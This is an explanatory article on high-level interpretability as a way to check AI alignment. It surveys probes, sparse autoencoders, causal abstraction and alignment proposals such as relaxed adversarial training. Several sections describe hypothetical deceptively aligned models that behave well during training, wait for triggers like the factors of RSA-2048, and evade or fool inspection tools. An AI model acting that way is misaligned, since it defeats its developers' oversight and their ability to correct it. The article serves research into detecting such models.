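# High-level interpretability for checking AI alignment

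## What is high-level interpretability?

High-level interpretability is research that explains and changes a neural network's internals in terms of objectives, beliefs, plans and traits. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and its purpose is to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much interpretability research starts with the smallest parts of a network and builds upward, whereas high-level interpretability looks directly for the facts that a plan for aligning a model depends on, such as whether the model has a goal and what the goal is. The name and the aim come from posts that the researchers Paul Colognese and Arun Jose wrote in 2022 and 2023. They were concerned with future, more capable systems and used small game-playing agents mainly as examples and test cases. Much of the research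 they asked for is now done under other names, mainly on large language models.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. An input, such as a sentence or a chess position, enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and a neuron is, roughly, one entry in that list. The calculation also depends on millions or billions of fixed numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts little by little until the network scores well at its task. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a developer can have a complete copy of a network without knowing how it works.

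Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write its update as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + A(xₗ) + F(xₗ + A(xₗ))

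where xₗ is the stream at layer l, A is attention, which moves information between token positions, and F is a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Since the blocks only ever add to the stream, its state at any layer is the sum of what the earlier parts wrote into it, and a researcher can ask what each part contributed. Among the works that Zhang and colleagues credit for this picture is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

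A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A single neuron is not always a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them as directions almost at right angles to one another. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The concepts then interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are present at once.

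A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this compression. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation x as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It first computes a list a of feature strengths and then rebuilds the activation from that list as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the activation. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate until the rebuilt activations no longer behave like the originals.

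A probe instead starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen. It is a small classifier, often linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They often obtain a steering vector by subtracting the activations on one set of inputs from those on a contrasting set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct tests of whether a feature influences the output or merely accompanies it.

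### Inner alignment and deceptive alignment

Two worries about training motivate this research, and the standard reference for both is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the human who designed it did the searching. Whether a network is an optimiser likewise depends on its internal structure, so it can't be determined from the network's outputs alone.

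A training algorithm is an optimiser that selects networks by a criterion the developers wrote down. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network may optimise for a different criterion. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective it was trained for. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either objective. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

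Testing this agent on blue doors is an obvious remedy, but that kind of test doesn't work on a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example in which an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after the first and second. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training doesn't change its objective and it can visit B in the remaining three. The best policy by the agent's own standard is therefore to behave perfectly until training ends.

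An aligned agent would also go to A twice. The two agents' training records are identical, so no one can use them to tell the agents apart. Adding more tests does not help either if the deceptive agent recognises them as tests.

The argument assumes that the deceiver is competent. An agent that misjudged when training had ended, or tried to serve both objectives at once, would reveal its deception, so good behaviour is some evidence against a clumsy deceiver. Hubinger and colleagues also list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends across training updates, have some representation of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. They were describing a hypothetical in 2019, and they distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. One answer they considered was to select models by their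 internal workings as well as their performance. They judged the transparency methods of the time too limited for that, and they worried that an inspector would need to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them.

### The definition and its questions

Colognese took up this line of thought in his 2022 post, written under the mentorship of Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper. He wrote that the ultimate aim of high-level interpretability is to produce robust and general methods for understanding and manipulating models' internals at whatever level the relevant alignment proposals need. An alignment proposal is a concrete plan for making or keeping an AI system aligned. By this definition, a fact about a network matters if some step of a plan depends on it, so the plans determine what counts as "high-level". Robustness and generality are demanding requirements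 because Colognese had in mind models that did not yet exist.

In practice the research asks a handful of questions about a model.

- Is it optimising at all? A chess network might search among possible moves, or it might apply a stock of habits that happen to produce good ones.
- What is it optimising for? One chess network could aim at the opponent's king and another at the queen. The two aims overlap a good deal, since winning the queen usually helps to win the game. It also matters how far ahead in time the objective extends.
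- What does it believe? A language model that gives directions to the Eiffel Tower presumably stores something about where the tower is.
- Can researchers change any of this? They might redirect a maze-solving agent from one object to another, or edit the language model so that it places the tower in Rome and gives different directions from London as a result.

Jose described the targets as properties with a single answer for the whole model. Jose also added the example of myopia, which means optimizing only for immediate results. Colognese proposed checking the answers with auditing games, in which one team builds a model with a known hidden property and another team has to find it.

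### One chess network, described twice

Circuit analysis explains a network from the bottom up, by tracing how neurons, features and attention heads compute a behaviour. Suppose someone trains a chess network on a reward for capturing the queen. A circuit-level description would list the network's neurons, the positions that activate each one and the weights that connect them. A high-level description might be that the network searches for moves that win the queen. People could read an accurate circuit-level description without noticing that objective. If the high-level description is true, it predicts what the network will do in positions nobody has examined, including those that matter most to its owner, where taking the queen loses the game.

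Researchers have studied a real network of this kind, Leela Chess Zero, at both levels. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the studies cover only the network, which plays strongly by itself. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's layers down into sparse features and gives a detailed causal account, most of it about a single move in one position. White could checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, yet the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Three features carried the information that a white bishop also controlled h7. When Lin and colleagues steered the network strongly against those features, the probability of the checkmate fell to 0.7%. When they instead switched off a feature that represents a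 white pawn on g2, it rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses low-level evidence to support a high-level conclusion, that the chess network Leela looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. They found attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, 22 of them for knights, and one head in a late layer that carries information from the square of a future move back to the square of the move about to be played. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, had an effect at least as strong as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe could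 also predict the network's best next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

Saying that a network looks ahead is a weaker claim than saying that it searches, because it could represent one good continuation without comparing it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, which is closer to search, though the extent depends heavily on the position. None of this evidence identifies an objective, which the sentence about the queen would require.

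A high-level label can also be correct but not enough to predict what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers settle on the winning move but the network outputs a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers shifted towards safer play and overrode its result. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Anyone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all of them. A high-level description therefore has to cover how the part it names competes with the rest of the network.

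High-level interpretability and circuit analysis share most of their tools. Jenner and colleagues used probes and direct interventions on attention heads in the same study, and researchers use SAEs in both approaches. The approaches differ in where an investigation starts and which facts count as an answer.

### From toy agents to language models

*Trying to isolate objectives*, published at the start of 2023, describes Jose's early attempt to find an objective inside a network. He trained a small agent on one reward until it knew its environment well, then trained it further on an unrelated reward. Since the agent had little left to learn about the environment, he reasoned, the second round of training should mostly change its objective, and the difference in weights before and after should show where the objective is. This did not work because the training also changed other things, including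 the agent's learned habits of action. He then subtracted the difference from the original agent, hoping to make it avoid the second reward, and retrained it briefly to restore its competence. The agent showed no tendency to avoid that reward. Jose concluded that he had unknowingly assumed that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the change in the objective.

He also admitted that he had started experimenting before working out what an objective is. An agent might store only a pointer to something in its environment, or it might have no single objective and act on habits that different situations trigger. In September 2023 Colognese and Jose published a joint agenda that began by defining an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. They hoped that reliably detecting objectives would solve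 inner alignment directly, and they expected their top-down work to eventually connect with bottom-up circuit analysis.

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which described a top-down approach that drew on cognitive neuroscience. They compared circuit analysis to the view that thought consists of connections between individual neurons, and preferred the view that it consists of patterns of activity across populations of neurons. In their basic method, researchers write prompts that bring out a concept or process, such as honesty, to different degrees. They record the model's activations and fit a linear model to find the direction along which the activations differ. They can then monitor the activations along that direction or shift them along it. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by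 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model.

They also argued that circuits could probably never explain a network fully, because networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. That inference seems hasty, because Lin and colleagues found the same redundancy in Leela and described it with circuit-level tools. In Leela, similar features recur in several layers, and removing any one of them has little effect.

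Representation engineering supplied much of what Colognese and Jose's agenda lacked, especially methods that work on large language models. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the field into reading representations and controlling them, which matches the "understanding and manipulating" of the 2022 definition fairly closely. But the researcher has to name the concept in advance. A direction for honesty doesn't reveal a model's objective, which may be something nobody thought to write prompts about.

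In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden misaligned objective, then had teams who did not know the objective investigate the model. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a fixed list of concepts. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes several, including Activation Oracles, which learn from question-and-answer pairs to answer questions about another model's activations, and natural language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding an activation from a written description of it.

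## What do alignment proposals need to know about a model's internals?

Listing what each step of an alignment proposal assumes about a model's internals turns the proposal into a specification for interpretability. The simplest proposal is to inspect a trained model before releasing it, and to discard it and train another if something is wrong. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, called this a mulligan, a golf term for a second try after a bad shot. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) lists it first among the benefits of interpretability. "Inspect the model" leaves several details unspecified, and proposals differ on all of them.

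- Which property matters. Inspectors might need to know the model's objective, what it believes, how far ahead it plans or whether it optimises at all.
- Whether they only read the property or also change it. Developers who are willing to discard a model can make do with reading.
- Whether it is enough to catch some bad models. A tool that finds a third of dangerous objectives is valuable to a company that would otherwise find none, but the company can't use it to show that a model has no dangerous objective.
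- Whether the answer must hold only on the inputs that the inspectors tried, or on every input the model could meet.
- Whether they use the tool during training or afterwards. If training rewards a model for good readings, it may produce a model on which the tool no longer works.

Catching a bad model and retraining it requires fairly little knowledge of its internals if the model has merely learned the wrong objective, like the maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, thought it plausible that inspection would catch such a model. He thought it unlikely to catch a deceptively aligned one, because the inspection tools would have to work even while the model was trying to fool them.

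### Relaxed adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model misbehaves, then train it to behave properly on them. Daniel Ziegler described one such project in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022). His team wanted a text generator that would never introduce an injury, which stood in for some future catastrophe. They trained a classifier to recognise injuries, and the system drew new samples until the classifier accepted one. Adversarial training doesn't require looking inside the model, but someone has to produce the inputs that make it fail.

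*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) is concerned with inputs that nobody can produce. Its main example, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring competition. Nobody knew its two prime factors, though someone would probably publish them one day. A deceptive model could behave well until the factors appeared in its input. It could check them with a single multiplication, but its developers couldn't include them in training without first factoring the number. The trigger could also be a date, such as 2030, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2019.

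Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description.

Behaviour is "unacceptable" here if it violates a standard that satisfies two conditions. First, developers should be content with a model that always meets the standard and earns a high reward on average. Second, meeting the standard shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Developers can therefore rely on ordinary training for good performance and use the overseer only to prevent the worst behaviour.

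Ordinary testing gives a weak guarantee of acceptability even when there is no hidden trigger. Suppose a model acted acceptably on all n occasions in training and will act on m occasions after release, with the same unknown chance of misbehaving each time. If every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset, the probability of at least one unacceptable act after release is

m / (m + n + 1)

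A model that acts as often after release as it did in training has about an even chance of doing something unacceptable. To reduce that chance to 1%, developers would need the model to act about a hundred times as often in training as after release. The calculation assumes that inputs after release come from the same distribution as those in training, but a deceptive model would look for any difference between them.

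Relaxed adversarial training therefore adds a penalty to the training loss. If α is the adversary's description and x is an input that the model meets after release, the penalty is

P(x fits α) × P(the model acts unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

The adversary looks for a description that makes this product large, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The first factor, the probability of an input that fits the description, keeps the test fair. Any model would fail on "an input that would make the model kill everyone", but this description adds little to the penalty if such inputs are very unlikely.

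The overseer who estimates these probabilities is a person who answers questions with the model's help, an arrangement called amplification. This help is meant to make the overseer aware of every trigger the model can identify. But a misaligned model would then be helping to judge itself. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests instead using an earlier version of the model that the developers already trust, and checking often enough that the current version can't learn to fool it between checks.

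Hubinger then worked out that the scheme also requires the overseer's confidence in a model to be justified and every unacceptable model to have some failure that the adversary can find and describe. These conditions are easier to meet than they sound because the overseer can reject any model it doesn't understand. The hardest condition is that training can find an acceptable model that is both competitive and transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is acceptable. Without such a model, the overseer would reject everything. Hubinger concluded that the scheme should mostly work if this degree of transparency is possible, but has little chance otherwise.

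He listed what an overseer might need to see:

- what the model knows, including knowledge that doesn't show in its output
- which factors influence its decisions most
- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct
- what criterion it uses to choose among strategies, if it searches

Most of this reappears in the questions that Colognese and Jose later asked under the name of high-level interpretability.

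The overseer also needs a definite property to check. Checking for deception itself may fail because a deceptive model may hide its deception, and penalising it may only teach it to hide better. Hubinger preferred to check for something a model must have before it can become deceptive. His main candidate was choosing outputs based on their consequences. A myopic model, in his sense, instead chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what a group of people would have answered.

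In a later research agenda he set out the conditions for such a property. Every model that has it must be safe from deception, and the overseer must be able to recognise it reliably in models that aren't deceptive. There must also be a buffer between the acceptable models and the deceptive ones, made up of models that fail the check but are still harmless. The buffer has to be wide enough that training can't cross it between two checks, and the penalty has to push any model inside it back towards the acceptable ones. But a wider buffer excludes more models that are safe and useful, so the property can't be too strict. It is a conjecture that myopia meets all these conditions.

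Training a model on the overseer's verdict could also make that verdict unreliable. Hubinger acknowledged that such training might produce a model with obscure internals that passes the check without having the property. He hoped this would be an ordinary overfitting problem, because before deception arises the overseer only has to deal with a training algorithm that exploits flaws in the check, not a model that plans around it. This argument is not evidence that the check would hold.

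### Microscope AI

Olah also suggested that developers might not have to build agents. They could train a model to predict data, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves. He called this microscope AI. In his example, a microscope version of Google Translate would give users what the network had learned about language, in a form people can read, instead of translations.

In the version that Hubinger analysed in 2020, developers first use interpretability tools to verify that the predictive model isn't optimising for anything, and then use them to extract what it knows. The check for optimisation has to cover the whole network, but extraction can be partial, because even a single new fact about chemistry is worth having.

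The check may not make sense even in principle. A good model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", which probably requires some kind of optimisation. One reader of Hubinger's 2019 post gave the example of predicting Apple's share price on the day of a product launch. A sufficiently powerful predictor might try to solve an engineering problem itself to estimate whether Apple's engineers had solved it.

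Extraction may also become harder once models surpass human ability. Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models improved, up to roughly human ability, and then increasingly alien. People would gain most from a microscope where the model knows things they don't, but they may be least able to recognise the model's concepts there.

Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Hubinger considered them more promising for a small number of important decisions, where involving a person is only a small disadvantage, than for robotics or large numbers of minor decisions.

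### The demands in eleven proposals

All eleven proposals in Hubinger's overview rely on tools for looking inside models. Three have such tools in their names, and five use relaxed adversarial training. The other three are microscope AI, a scheme of periodic inspection, and STEM AI. In STEM AI, developers train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics and verify that its reasoning is confined to those subjects. Hubinger says what the tools would have to achieve but mostly not how, so the overview is more useful for comparing what the proposals require than for judging whether anyone can meet those requirements.

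Periodic inspection is the closest alternative to relaxed adversarial training. Developers train a model to imitate a person who has access to an earlier version of it, then repeat the process with the improved model. The person inspects the new version in each round. Because nobody trains on the inspection results, the model has no direct pressure to look acceptable. But the model might become deceptive during training and begin to hide it before the next inspection. Relaxed adversarial training applies pressure throughout training, which might prevent deception from arising, but it also puts pressure on the inspection tool.

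How developers train a model also affects how hard it is to inspect. Rewarding it for answers that people approve of creates an incentive to deceive those people, and perhaps to obscure its internals if the internals count towards approval. Training an agent together with a second network that learns what to reward leaves two networks to check. This arrangement may also reward results that take many steps to achieve, which makes myopia harder to verify. If a model should optimize only for its next step, inspectors have to detect whether it plans further ahead. If it is allowed to plan within an episode, they have to establish that its plans stop when the episode ends.

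In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and each can inspect the other's internals for evidence of bad reasoning. A simple ban on deception doesn't work because one debater may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe. The debaters would also need examples of deception to learn from, and getting them seems to require training deceptive models. STEM AI is meant to avoid some of these problems by producing a model that knows little about people and so can't easily manipulate them. But a model that thinks only about science could still create another model whose thinking isn't limited to science.

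*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that researchers need to read and edit only a model's knowledge, and can leave its plans and values opaque. Many parts of a capable system have to use this knowledge, so the system should store it in a consistent format, and researchers who worked out the format could read all of it at once. They could then find the model's concept of human values, for example, and train the model to pursue it. This would help with eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report its knowledge even when people can't check the answer. It would also help with retargeting the search, which means finding a model's search process and giving it a different goal, because researchers would already have the concept to use as the new goal.

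The essay also reports evidence against its premise. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model still didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. An edit to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular cheeses. The essay suggests that unified knowledge may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers haven't found it yet. Neither possibility gives much support to a plan that depends on unified knowledge.

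### The demands compared

The table adds one more proposal, oversight of objectives, in which an overseer reads a model's objective and intervenes if it is bad. Unless noted otherwise, the entries describe what each proposal would need to work against a deceptive model.

| Proposal | Property | Read or change | Catch some or rule out all | Inputs covered | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before deployment | Harmful objectives, deception | Read, then discard the model | Some is useful; all for a guarantee | Every input | After training, ideally also at intervals during it |
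| Relaxed adversarial training | Acceptability, such as myopia | Read, and change through training | All | Every input, including those people can only describe | During training |
| Oversight of objectives | The objective the model pursues | Read, then stop or retrain the model | All harmful objectives | Every input | During training, and afterwards if objectives can change |
| Retargeting the search | The search process and the concept it aims at | Change directly | All, since a second search process would keep its old goal | Every input | After training, or repeatedly during it |
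| Eliciting latent knowledge | What the model knows, reported or not | Read | All knowledge relevant to the question | Every input, including those where people can't check the answer | During or after training |
| Microscope AI | Absence of optimisation, then the model's knowledge | Read | All optimisation; some knowledge is useful | Those used in training and study, since nobody deploys the model | Check during training, extract afterwards |

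Proposals throughout the table need information about a model's objectives and knowledge, but only retargeting the search requires editing the internals directly. In the other proposals, developers can discard the model, retrain it or use what they have read from its internals. Proposals most often need a claim about the whole network, usually that it contains nothing of a certain kind. An inspector can show that a network has a harmful objective by finding one, but failing to find one shows little unless the inspection covered the whole network.

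### What meeting the demands would achieve

In 2022 Evan R. Murphy, who wrote a series of posts on the case for interpretability research, examined seven scenarios in which researchers fully met some of these demands. He considered what would follow for inner alignment and three other criteria from Hubinger's overview. Outer alignment is whether the objective that developers train for is itself a good one. Training competitiveness is how the resources a method needs compare with those of less careful methods, and performance competitiveness is how useful the resulting system is.

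- *Full understanding of any network.* Inspectors could find nearly every kind of inner misalignment. Developers could also catch failed training runs early and correct inefficiencies, though the tools might be expensive to run.
- *Detecting optimisers and reading their goals.* This would test inner alignment directly. It wouldn't by itself produce an aligned model, so developers might have to train and discard many.
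- *Reliable lie detection.* Developers could ask a model about its goals. A myopic model would have no reason to withhold the answer, but a model with long-term goals might refuse to give one.
- *Verifying myopia.* This would largely rule out deceptive alignment, though not other inner failures. Researchers disagree about whether myopic systems would perform well enough.
- *Locating a model's beliefs about what it has observed.* An overseer could search through the things a model might come to believe it had seen, including the factors of RSA-2048, which is what relaxed adversarial training needs. It would improve inner alignment at some extra cost in training.
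- *Detecting whether a model represents people.* The main beneficiary would be STEM AI, whose usefulness is limited by its subject matter.
- *Reading a model's beliefs about training and deployment.* Developers could release a model only in settings that it can't distinguish from training. This would remove the cue that a deceptive model waits for, but it might also restrict what the model could do, and the model could still misbehave at random.

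In Murphy's analysis, the direct gain from interpretability is nearly always in inner alignment. The gains in outer alignment and performance are mostly indirect, because better inspection would make it possible to use proposals that are strong in those respects but don't deal well with inner misalignment. The effects on the cost of training are mixed. These conclusions depend on the tools being nearly perfect, and Murphy doubted that a lie detector with 99% accuracy would be good enough for a very powerful system.

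None of the scenarios deals adequately with a model that behaves well only because it is mistaken or ignorant. Such a model might have no deceptive plans when inspectors examine it, but form them after release when it learns something new. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know how new information would affect the model's objective.

### Which demands are hardest

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) arranges the demands in eight levels, roughly by difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 concern parts of a network that researchers choose to study. Level 1 is learning what a part does, level 2 is learning why training produced it, and level 3 is building tools that stay accurate when developers train the model on the tools' output. For example, if a level 3 tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, training the model until the report disappears should remove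 that interest, not just hide it from the tool. In 2022, Hubinger saw essentially no progress on level 3.

Levels 4 to 6 extend the same three abilities to the whole network, but only for models that aren't deceptive. Researchers can then say whether a property is present anywhere in the network. Eliciting latent knowledge from such models belongs at level 4 and relaxed adversarial training at level 6. Level 7 is the ability to detect deception as it develops, while the model tries to hide it, and level 8 is the ability to train it away. The order is Hubinger's own estimate, and one commenter questioned part of it, doubting that understanding the training process would do much to make tools withstand training.

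Hubinger thought solving alignment would become feasible at level 6. At that level, the tools have to withstand gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which improves a network in small local steps that researchers might learn to follow. At levels 7 and 8, they have to withstand a capable model that can plan. Such a model might commit to acting aligned until something very unusual happens, which would leave little deceptive reasoning to find. Hubinger acknowledged that gradient descent has some advantages over such a model, since it acts directly on the weights and usually uses far more computing power.

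Tools at levels 4 and 5 are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, and they can't establish which models those are. Level 6 offers a way around this if developers can use it to prevent some precondition of deception, such as long-term planning, from ever developing. But this works only if deception actually requires that precondition. Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave much like one with a long horizon. An inspector could then measure the horizon correctly and still pass a deceptive model.

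## What makes a high-level description of a network correct?

A high-level description such as "the network is trying to win the queen" is a claim about a system made of numbers and arithmetic. To test it, a researcher has to say which activations correspond to the objective and what the network would do differently if the description were false. Most attempts start with a probe, whose accuracy is easy to misread.

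### What a probe measures

In their 2023 agenda, Colognese and Jose used probes to look for the information that an agent's objective depends on, and they treated a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information. The mutual information between a concept C and an activation Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about C:

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An agent that walks to a piece of cheese in a maze has to take the cheese's position into account, so they expected the activations behind its choice of path to have high mutual information with that position. A reader objected that probes don't measure this, and they added a correction.

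The objection follows from the data-processing inequality. A network computes Z from its input X, so Z can't reveal anything about C that X doesn't:

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X)

The picture of the maze already contains all the information about the cheese's location that the activations could contain. If probe scores measured mutual information, they would be highest on the raw picture and could not rise from one layer to the next. In practice, a probe can score higher on a later layer than on the input.

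What a probe measures is usable information, the information that predictors of a particular kind can extract. Let V be the kind of probe in use, such as all linear classifiers. If H_V(C) is the lowest average prediction loss that these probes can reach without seeing the activation, and H_V(C | Z) is the lowest they can reach when they see it, the usable information is

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

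Processing can increase usable information. Suppose C is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 otherwise. The two bits together determine C, so they carry one bit of information about it. But the best linear probe on them has the same average loss as guessing, so the usable information is zero. If a network has a hidden unit that computes C, a linear probe on that unit can predict C perfectly. The usable information has risen from zero to one bit, while the mutual information hasn't changed.

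A high score therefore shows that a concept is easy for that kind of probe to read at some point in the network. A sufficiently powerful probe could find the cheese in the raw picture, so we would learn little about the network from its success. Researchers sometimes correct for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracting its accuracy on them from the original score.

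This correction doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output copies the second unit. A probe can read x + y from the first unit with perfect accuracy, but deleting that unit wouldn't change the output. A probe for deception could fail in the same way, by reading something that has no effect on what the model does.

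### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network uses a concept in the way a description claims. The description must be a high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A map then assigns a group of neurons to each variable and translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The map may leave some neurons unassigned.

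The test concerns interventions, in which a researcher sets part of a system to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that the map can translate,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates the intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the high-level model.

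*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such map combines three simplifications. It ignores some variables, merges others into groups, and merges values that make no difference. The paper's example of merging values is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson made it peck, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. A plan that depends on whether a model is deceptive needs the same kind of merging, because a separate variable for every possible lie would be of little use.

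Researchers usually run the test with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold a variable. Then they run it on another input, called the base, and replace the same activations with the recorded ones. The high-level model predicts the resulting output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this prediction is correct.

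### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network outputs x + y + z, and someone proposes that it first computes S = x + y at a certain location and then adds z. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the proposal is right, copying the activations at that location from the source run into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

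An output of 12 supports the proposal, but other proposals predict it too. Each number in this source is three more than the corresponding number in the base, so the output would be the same whichever two inputs the location held. A different source is needed to tell these proposals apart.

| What the location contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
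|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

If each of the three inputs is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible combinations and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The proposal is exactly right if it predicts the output for every pair. In the network with the unused unit, swapping that unit never changes the output, so the prediction is correct only when x + y is the same in the base and the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 6.7%, the share of pairs for which this holds, even though the probe's accuracy on the unit is 100%.

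Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in a real language model. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge how two sentences are logically related, and it reached 88.5% accuracy on a difficult test set. Their high-level model computes the relation between matching phrases and combines these relations into an answer. For each phrase and each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples, tried all million swaps, and looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the predicted effect. They found the relation between the object phrases with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The best location was in the fourth layer, above one of the adjectives. For almost all the phrases, the high-level model correctly described BERT on a substantial set of examples, though not on all.

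Partial success of this kind is normal, and researchers often report it as an average, which can obscure a rare but important failure. If the adding network departed from the proposal only when the base input was (9, 9, 9), the proposal would still have an accuracy of 99.9%. A deceptive model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 would depart from it far more rarely, and no one could include that input among the swaps, since the factors are unknown. The result also depends on which swaps the researcher tries.

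John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a related distinction in *The Plan* (2023). He argues that approximation does little harm as long as it is equally good everywhere. If a stated goal is never more than ε away from what people want, then the best outcome by the stated goal is at most 2ε worse than the best outcome by their own standard. Approximation is a problem when the error is small in most situations and large in a few, because an optimizer tends to find those few. His example is a Soviet factory that makes useless tiny nails when planners count nails, and useless lumps of metal when planners weigh them.

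### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In a trained network, a variable may be a direction that runs across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search for such cases. The method learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping values along some of the new axes has the effects that the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues used a learned rotation to match a trained network to a simple algorithm for comparing pairs of shapes, although the algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights.

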